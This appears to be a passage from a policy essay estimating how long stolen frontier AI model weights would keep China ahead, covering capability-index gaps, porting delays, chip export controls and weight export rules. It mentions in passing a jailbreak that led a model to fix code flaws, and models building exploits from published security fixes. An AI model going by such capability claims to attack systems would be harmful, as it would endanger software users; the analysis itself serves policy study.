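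Stanford's 2.7% has to be converted into months before it can be compared with figures in months. GPT-5.2 Pro scored roughly 152 on Epoch AI's index in December 2025, and 2.7% of that is about four points. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had been gaining 14 points a year, so four points is three to four months of progress.

People using the same index can get different gaps, because scores jump when new models come out. Suppose American models score 150 in January and 158 in May, and a Chinese model scores 155 in July. The gap is two months counting back to the American model just above it, six months counting back to the one just below, and about three and a half months using a line drawn between the two. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers smooth lines. This problem may partly explain Epoch AI's four-month figure, since the open-weight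 models were 8 points behind on average, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

In hacking, the gap also depends on whether it is measured by first success or by reliability. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's long simulated attack, three months after Mythos Preview first did, but it succeeded in only one of ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports that K3 never took full control of its target in 41 exploit-building tasks, whereas the strongest American models did so in 20 on average.

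GLM-5.3 came closer. In an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged it strong at building complete exploits without human help, an ability that Mythos Preview had been the first to show five months earlier. Citing that finding, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China said in a joint report that a safe six-month lead can no longer be assumed in cybersecurity. Five months is close to six, however. The larger change was that anyone could now download a model with this ability, whereas Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

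A fair estimate of the Chinese lag is seven months for overall ability and four to seven months for hacking. All these estimates measure the age of the American model that a Chinese one has just matched. The thief's advantage lasts until Chinese developers match the newest American model, which can take longer. Suppose the best Chinese model scores 162, a level that American models passed six months ago, and the American record is now 174. If Chinese models gain 14 points a year, they will need about ten months to reach 174.

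AI progress may be speeding up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November, about 22 points above GPT-5.2 Pro's score eleven months earlier. At the old pace, the record would have been about 165 by then. A few strong releases don't establish a trend, but for now the seven-month estimate, which is based on past data, may understate the head start from stealing the newest models.

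### Porting time

Two months is a guess at the delay. Porting DeepSeek's V4 Pro to AMD's chips took about four weeks, with help from a public community of engineers. There seems to be no published record of how long it took to get a model not designed for Huawei's Ascend chips running well on them. V4 is a poor guide because DeepSeek optimised it for Ascends before release.

Even DeepSeek has had to convert its models for some Huawei chips. Cunningham explains that DeepSeek trains in FP8, an 8-bit format for numbers with a decimal point. Huawei's Ascend 910C can't process FP8 directly, so the weights have to be converted to 8-bit whole numbers. The newer 950 series supports FP8. If an American developer stored its weights in a format specific to Nvidia's chips, a thief would have to do a similar conversion and then test the model for lost quality.

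On Nvidia chips the delay could be much shorter. CAISI downloaded V4 Pro, ran it on rented H200s and B200s, and published results on nine benchmarks a week after the model's release. But CAISI could use public software, while a thief would have to write or adapt software to run the stolen model.

Later thefts from the same company might need little porting. The version of V4 Flash that DeepSeek released on 31 July has the same design and size as April's and differs only in its post-training, so software written for the April version would also run the July one. If an American developer updated a model in the same way, a thief who had already ported the old version could swap in the new weights and be running them in days.

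### How quickly the advantage shrinks

With a two-month delay, the head start in months is:

| American lead | Stolen 4 months after release | Stolen on release day | Stolen 3 months before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None (−2) | 2 | 5 |
| 7 months | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 9 months | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Each extra month of porting takes a month off every entry.

These figures understate how much better an early theft is. The stolen model's margin over Chinese models is largest on the first day and shrinks to zero by the end of the head start. If Chinese models improve steadily by 14 points a year, a thief with an eight-month head start begins about 9 points ahead, while one with a one-month head start begins about 1 point ahead. The first thief starts with eight times the margin and stays ahead for eight times as long. If the benefit at any moment is proportional to the margin, the total benefit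 of the early theft is about 64 times as large. In practice, the margin would fall in steps as Chinese companies released new models.

New American releases also reduce the value of a stolen model. Epoch AI listed Fable 5.1 at 166 on 23 October and reported a score 8 points higher for Fable 5.2 less than three weeks later (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). A thief still porting Fable 5.1 then would have seen its successor go on sale. The new release wouldn't help Chinese developers match Fable 5.1 sooner, except by giving them a better teacher model to query through accounts. It would matter more to an agency using the stolen model against American targets, because the defenders would by then have a stronger one.

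Models that need less computing power can displace a stolen one before any Chinese model surpasses it. DeepSeek says that the July version of V4 Flash substantially outperforms April's preview of V4 Pro on several agent and coding tests, although Flash uses only about a quarter as many active parameters. The two releases were 14 weeks apart. A company short of chips would have good reason to drop a stolen model that needs many of them once a small Chinese model was nearly as good.

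The saving in training also shrinks. If the cost of training a model to a given level falls fourfold a year, as Ord assumed for GPT-4, then the computing power a thief saved would be worth less than half as much after seven months.

Chinese companies may also have better models than is publicly known. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Americans would be foolish to assume otherwise. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it worked on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so its staff had the model before the public could download it. An unpublished model would shorten the head start for the company that owned it, but not for an agency without access to it.

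Several things could lengthen the advantage, most of all repeated theft. Suppose spies had lasting access to an American company and copied a new model every three months, each time three months before its release. Each model would start eight months ahead of the best Chinese one and still be five months ahead when the spies copied the next, so the advantage would last as long as they had access.

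Slower Chinese progress would also prolong a thief's advantage by delaying the arrival of a lawful alternative. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months, citing export controls and the crackdown on distillation. Moonshot expects to release models half as often if it loses its overseas chips, and Z.ai has already had a model delayed. Going from a release every six months to one a year would raise the average age of a company's newest model from three months to six, adding about three months to its lag even if each model were as good as before. Releases by other Chinese companies would offset part of that delay.

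### Gains that outlast the model

A thief would keep some of the benefit of the stolen model after better models had replaced it. A company could train several generations of student models on text that the stolen model had written. But in the experiments on small models, a student that trained on a weaker teacher's output got worse, so a developer would have to drop most of this text once its own models had overtaken the stolen one.

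Student models would retain the abilities they gained from the stolen model, and their owner could share them more freely than the stolen weights. Just Security cites the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, which found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Student models could spread in the same way, including to military units that Beijing would never trust with the stolen weights. The developer would also keep the results of any research that the stolen model had sped up.

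For an intelligence service, the longest-lasting gain might be the flaws the model found in other people's software. A flaw stays useful until someone else finds it, the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. Users can be slow enough to install a fix that attackers have time to exploit the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. It built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each.

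Any agency can now do that with a free Chinese model. To offer an advantage, the stolen model would have to find flaws that nobody had fixed, and defenders might be using the same model to look for them. Defenders working with Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. A thief running the same model on the same programs would probably find many of the same flaws and lose the use of them as fixes were released.

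A thief who had the model before defenders did could use it to find security flaws and exploit them before they were fixed. Three months would be long enough to break into many networks, and fixing a flaw afterwards would not remove an intruder who had already set up another way in.

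## Do chip controls make up for weak security at American labs?

Chip controls reduce the damage from a stolen model only where that damage grows with the number of copies running. They could stop a Chinese company from offering the model to the whole country, but not an intelligence agency from using 64 chips to look for ways into foreign networks. Better security at American labs would protect against both, but it wouldn't slow China's training of its own models, as chip controls do.

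### If the models leak anyway

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects China to steal the most important early models. In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, he describes three stages of AI and rates the security he expects on a five-level scale. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs, and level 5 should usually stop a top-priority operation by a state such as China.

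| Stage of AI | Security he expects | What he expects to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the labour in AI research ten times as productive | Level 3 at most | China steals it easily if it wants to |
| Outperforms top human experts | Level 4 at most | China probably steals it |
| Far beyond any human | Higher, partly because AI helps with security | Theft probably fails |

Rivals with the same models would differ mainly in how many chips they have, how quickly they adapt a model and how well they use it. Greenblatt thinks chips would matter most, because AI could speed up the other two. He concludes that export controls are particularly important but need to cover chips used for inference as well as for large training runs.

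RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reaches a similar view of chips without assuming any theft. It forecast that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025, because a country with fewer chips can still concentrate enough of them on one model. But the number of AI workers an economy can run depends on all its chips, and RAND put the American advantage at roughly ten to one. American models still lead by about seven months, so the forecast of equal models was premature. A theft would also give both countries equal models, and the number of chips each had would then determine how much work it could get out of them.

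The American advantage in computing power may be smaller than ten to one. Epoch AI's October count put 72% of recent computing power in the United States and 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. If the H20s in China serve models as well as H100s do, the ratio for inference could be closer to five to one.

Comparing countries' total computing power can also be misleading, because no American developer controls all the chips in the United States. At the end of 2025, a Chinese state project that pooled every AI chip on the mainland would have had slightly more computing power than OpenAI, though far less than Google. Greenblatt's argument therefore works best if China's chips stay divided among competing companies.

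Having more chips might not decide a war, either. A reader replying to Greenblatt asked who would win if both sides had the same superhuman AI but one had ten times the computing power and the other had five times as many drones.

### Can weight security wait?

Toby Ord's point that heavy use of inference makes stolen weights less valuable to a thief with few chips could lead someone to think that American labs needn't hurry. A simple formula for the expected damage from theft shows what that view leaves out:

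$$E = p\,(F + cK)$$

The expected damage from theft is *p*(*F* + *cK*), where *p* is the chance of theft, *F* is the damage from uses that need few chips, *K* is the number of chips the thief has and *c* is the damage that each chip adds. Chip controls lower *K*, and security lowers *p*. If *F* and *cK* were equal, halving the thief's chips would cut the expected damage by a quarter, while halving the chance of theft would cut it by half.

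Nobody has published good estimates of *F* or *c*. *F* is probably large for a model that can break into a company's network for $168, and small for one that is hardly better than a free Chinese model. Delaying weight security is therefore less risky for a model that has been on sale for months than for an unreleased one.

Chip controls may also raise *p* by giving Chinese developers more reason to steal a leading model. The harder the controls make it to train one, the more chip time a theft would save. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, an article in the American national security publication *The Cipher Brief*, makes the related argument that the United States can keep the lead that chip controls help provide only if it protects its companies' unreleased models.

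Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, sent to the Commerce Department in April 2025, supports tighter chip controls, the ban on H20 sales and export restrictions on certain model weights. Anthropic bases its case for chip controls largely on the cost of training, saying that by 2027, countries limited to older chips could pay ten times as much to train a model as countries with current ones. A thief would avoid that cost for the stolen model, so theft would undo much of what Anthropic wanted from the controls.

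*Silent Saboteurs*, a 2025 report by Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen of the research firm Rhodium Group, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have a business interest in holding back foreign competitors. That is a reason to check the two companies' claims about Chinese companies carefully, but the point about training costs doesn't depend on trusting them.

Even good chip controls and weight security would not stop distillation through API accounts, which uses American chips and needs no copy of the weights. CNAS (2026) adds that once one Chinese company has learned from an American model, other Chinese companies can learn from that company's model.

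*AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says that the White House's April memorandum on distillation needs to be accompanied by further measures on access to advanced chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that rivals will find a way around any single control, and it recommends several layers, including limits on the computing power available for training and on access to models.

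### How the H20 got through

Greenblatt's condition about inference matters because Nvidia could design the H20 around rules that mainly hampered training. *Ban the H20*, Somala's guest article for ChinaTalk, gives figures for how well the chip could still run models.

A chip generating text typically uses only about 10% of its peak arithmetic speed, compared with 30% to 50% in training, so the H20's slow arithmetic did little to slow it down when generating text. The H20 also had more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and read it faster (4.0 terabytes a second against 3.4). With few users at a time, it could produce 20% more tokens a second than the H100. A stolen 3-terabyte model would fit on 32 H20s, before allowing for the memory that users' conversations take up.

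Goujon and colleagues report that H20s also didn't count toward the caps on chip exports to most countries that the Biden administration announced in January 2025. By that spring, Chinese companies had ordered more than 1.3 million of them, worth over $16 billion, according to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The chip also had some use for training. The think tank says that Tencent installed H20s, probably in breach of separate US rules on supercomputers, in a facility it had used to train a large model.

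Somala also argues that Chinese companies run their models efficiently enough to offset the chip shortage. In his example, a country with a fifteenth of the hardware and a 30-fold advantage in efficiency could do twice as much inference as its rival. He bases this on DeepSeek's R1, which he says cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1.

That figure seems to compare prices. Goujon and colleagues list output prices of $2.19 per million tokens for R1 and $60 for o1, and estimate that OpenAI's gross margin is 50% to 75%. If DeepSeek made no profit, o1 would cost about 7 to 14 times as much to run as R1. Much of R1's efficiency comes from the design of DeepSeek's models, so a thief running an American model on the same chips would not get that part of the advantage.

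Somala's warning that controls take effect slowly is more useful. An older chip may do 60% to 70% as much inference as a current one, so chips that China has already bought stay useful for years. Stopping H20 sales in April 2025 did not affect the roughly 1.5 million H20s already in China. Controls meant to limit what a thief could do with a stolen model therefore have to start years before the theft.

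An export limit on memory speed would have covered the H20, but it would matter less now because Huawei's Ascend 950DT reads memory as fast as the H20. Production of the 950DT depends on scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the control on HBM itself is probably the most effective limit on Chinese inference.

### The case for selling chips

Selling the H200 to China weakens US export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each H200 contains six stacks of HBM, according to the Institute for Progress. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire notes that US rules ban exports of HBM to China when it is sold separately. The 600,000 or so H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong contain about 3.6 million stacks, roughly a third as many as Chinese firms stockpiled before the HBM controls began.

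Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The arrangement that allowed H200 sales to China gave the US government a 25% tariff on them. McGuire says the government allowed the sales partly because it feared that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. If Huawei could supply Chinese customers anyway, the controls would reduce American companies' sales without keeping chips from anyone who had stolen model weights.

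McGuire disputes the premise. He calculated that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even if it made two million chips the first year and four million the second. Epoch AI later estimated just under 4% for 2026, using a lower chip count. McGuire also estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power that year than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

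Huawei is short of memory and Chinese developers are short of chips, so imported H200s would mostly add to China's stock instead of replacing Huawei's chips. The best evidence against this is that Beijing has held back the H200s, presumably to protect its own chip industry. McGuire had taken Beijing's earlier refusal of H20s as a tactic for getting better chips, but Beijing then held back the better chips too.

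Together, the H200s in Hong Kong could run the lighter stolen model (100 billion active parameters) for about 3 to 4.5 million heavy users of AI agents, even if each chip did only as much inference as a Huawei Ascend. Each would probably do more, and engineers could get a stolen model working on them sooner than on Huawei's chips. Washington couldn't easily undo this by stopping sales later, because the chips already delivered would keep running.

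US policy on chip controls has been inconsistent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) observed that Washington had reopened H200 sales to China just as Congress was becoming more interested in stopping Chinese companies from renting advanced chips. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the loosening counterproductive because it regards chips as the United States' only structural advantage in AI.

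### Export rules on the models themselves

The January 2025 rule that capped chip exports also covered weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and exempted any model whose weights the developer had published. Mythos would have been at ten times that threshold if its final training run took 10^27 operations, the guess used in earlier sections. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule as an attempt to close gaps involving chip sales, cloud access and the theft of weights.

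The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule, and said the rule had "stifled American innovation". BIS formally repealed the control on weights in November 2026.

A rule requiring licences to export model weights can affect theft only indirectly, because thieves don't apply for licences. It can stop a company from putting its weights in a poorly protected foreign data centre or sharing them with a foreign partner, giving spies fewer places to attack. It might also help prosecutors act against a cloud company that knowingly hosted stolen weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that giving a foreigner access to weights is probably an export even without the 2025 rule. But without a listed category for weights, many such exports may not need a licence.

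*The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to control. Officials can track chips by serial number and inspect the buildings where they are supposed to be. They can't track stolen weights copied to a hard drive this way, but they can track the chips needed to run them.

The government's order to Anthropic of 12 June 2026 restricted access to models rather than chips. It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. The order relied partly on a power to stop exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China, yet it applied to foreigners everywhere.

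Treating remote access to a model as an export was new. BIS had said in three published opinions since 2009 that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. The Harvard Law Review essay called the government's theory a considerable stretch, because a user receives only answers and never sees the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

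The order ended before a court could settle the question. On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted some trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the limits on Mythos. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak that seems to have prompted the order as narrow. A user asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Blocking accounts would not stop an intruder from copying the weights. The ban on foreign employees was the only part of the order relevant to theft, since an employee can help a thief get in, and the government eased it within two weeks.

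The order also helped Chinese developers. According to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026), Z.ai's shares rose more than 30% on the next trading day, when the company released GLM-5.2 and presented its open weights as something no government could withdraw. If Washington used such orders often, Chinese agencies that rely on covert accounts would have more reason to steal the weights.

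Penalties after a theft might deter some thieves. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft" (Fedasiuk 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). Alibaba or ByteDance would have a lot to lose from sanctions, but a Chinese intelligence agency would have very little.

### Security or speed?

Anthropic told the Commerce Department in 2025 that the first country to develop "powerful AI" would gain a decisive strategic advantage. People who believe this can still disagree about how strict lab security should be. Strict security slows research because fewer employees can use the strongest models and moving data takes longer. If China is close behind, a lab might decide that the delay is too risky. But if China can copy each new model, working faster does little to lengthen the American lead. China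 would still be only a couple of months behind, though each month would represent more progress.

Whether strict security is worth slowing an American lab depends largely on how far ahead a theft would put China. If security slowed a lab by 10% for a year, the lab would lose about 1.2 months of progress. With a seven-month American lead, a model stolen three months before release would put the thief about eight months ahead of other Chinese developers. Security would be worth the delay if it reduced the chance of such a theft by more than about 15 percentage points (1.2 divided by 8). Because the thief's lead would shrink over those eight months, 30 points may be a fairer threshold.

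A thief who stole a model four months after its release would gain a head start of only one month. By this measure, the delay would do more harm than even a theft that was certain to happen. Strict security is therefore easiest to justify for unreleased models, but those are also the models that a lab's own researchers most want to use all day.

If the American lead were four months, the theft before release would give a head start of five months, and the threshold would rise from 15 to 24 points. This fits Greenblatt's remark that a more competitive Chinese AI industry makes security look somewhat less appealing and harder to defend politically. He still thinks improving security is important, and that labs need very strong security before anyone builds AI far beyond human ability.

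Counting months of lead leaves out damage that outlasts the model, such as continued access to networks it helped break into. Each month of lead would also be worth more if AI greatly sped up research.

American labs also have reason to hurry because they compete with one another. A company that slowed its work by 10% to protect its weights could lose customers to other American companies long before a Chinese company caught up. Security rules that applied to every leading American developer would reduce that problem.

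Some people doubt that any company could protect a file in daily use for two years if stealing it were one of China's top intelligence priorities. Weaker protection would still help, because each month it delayed a model's theft would shorten the thief's head start by a month.
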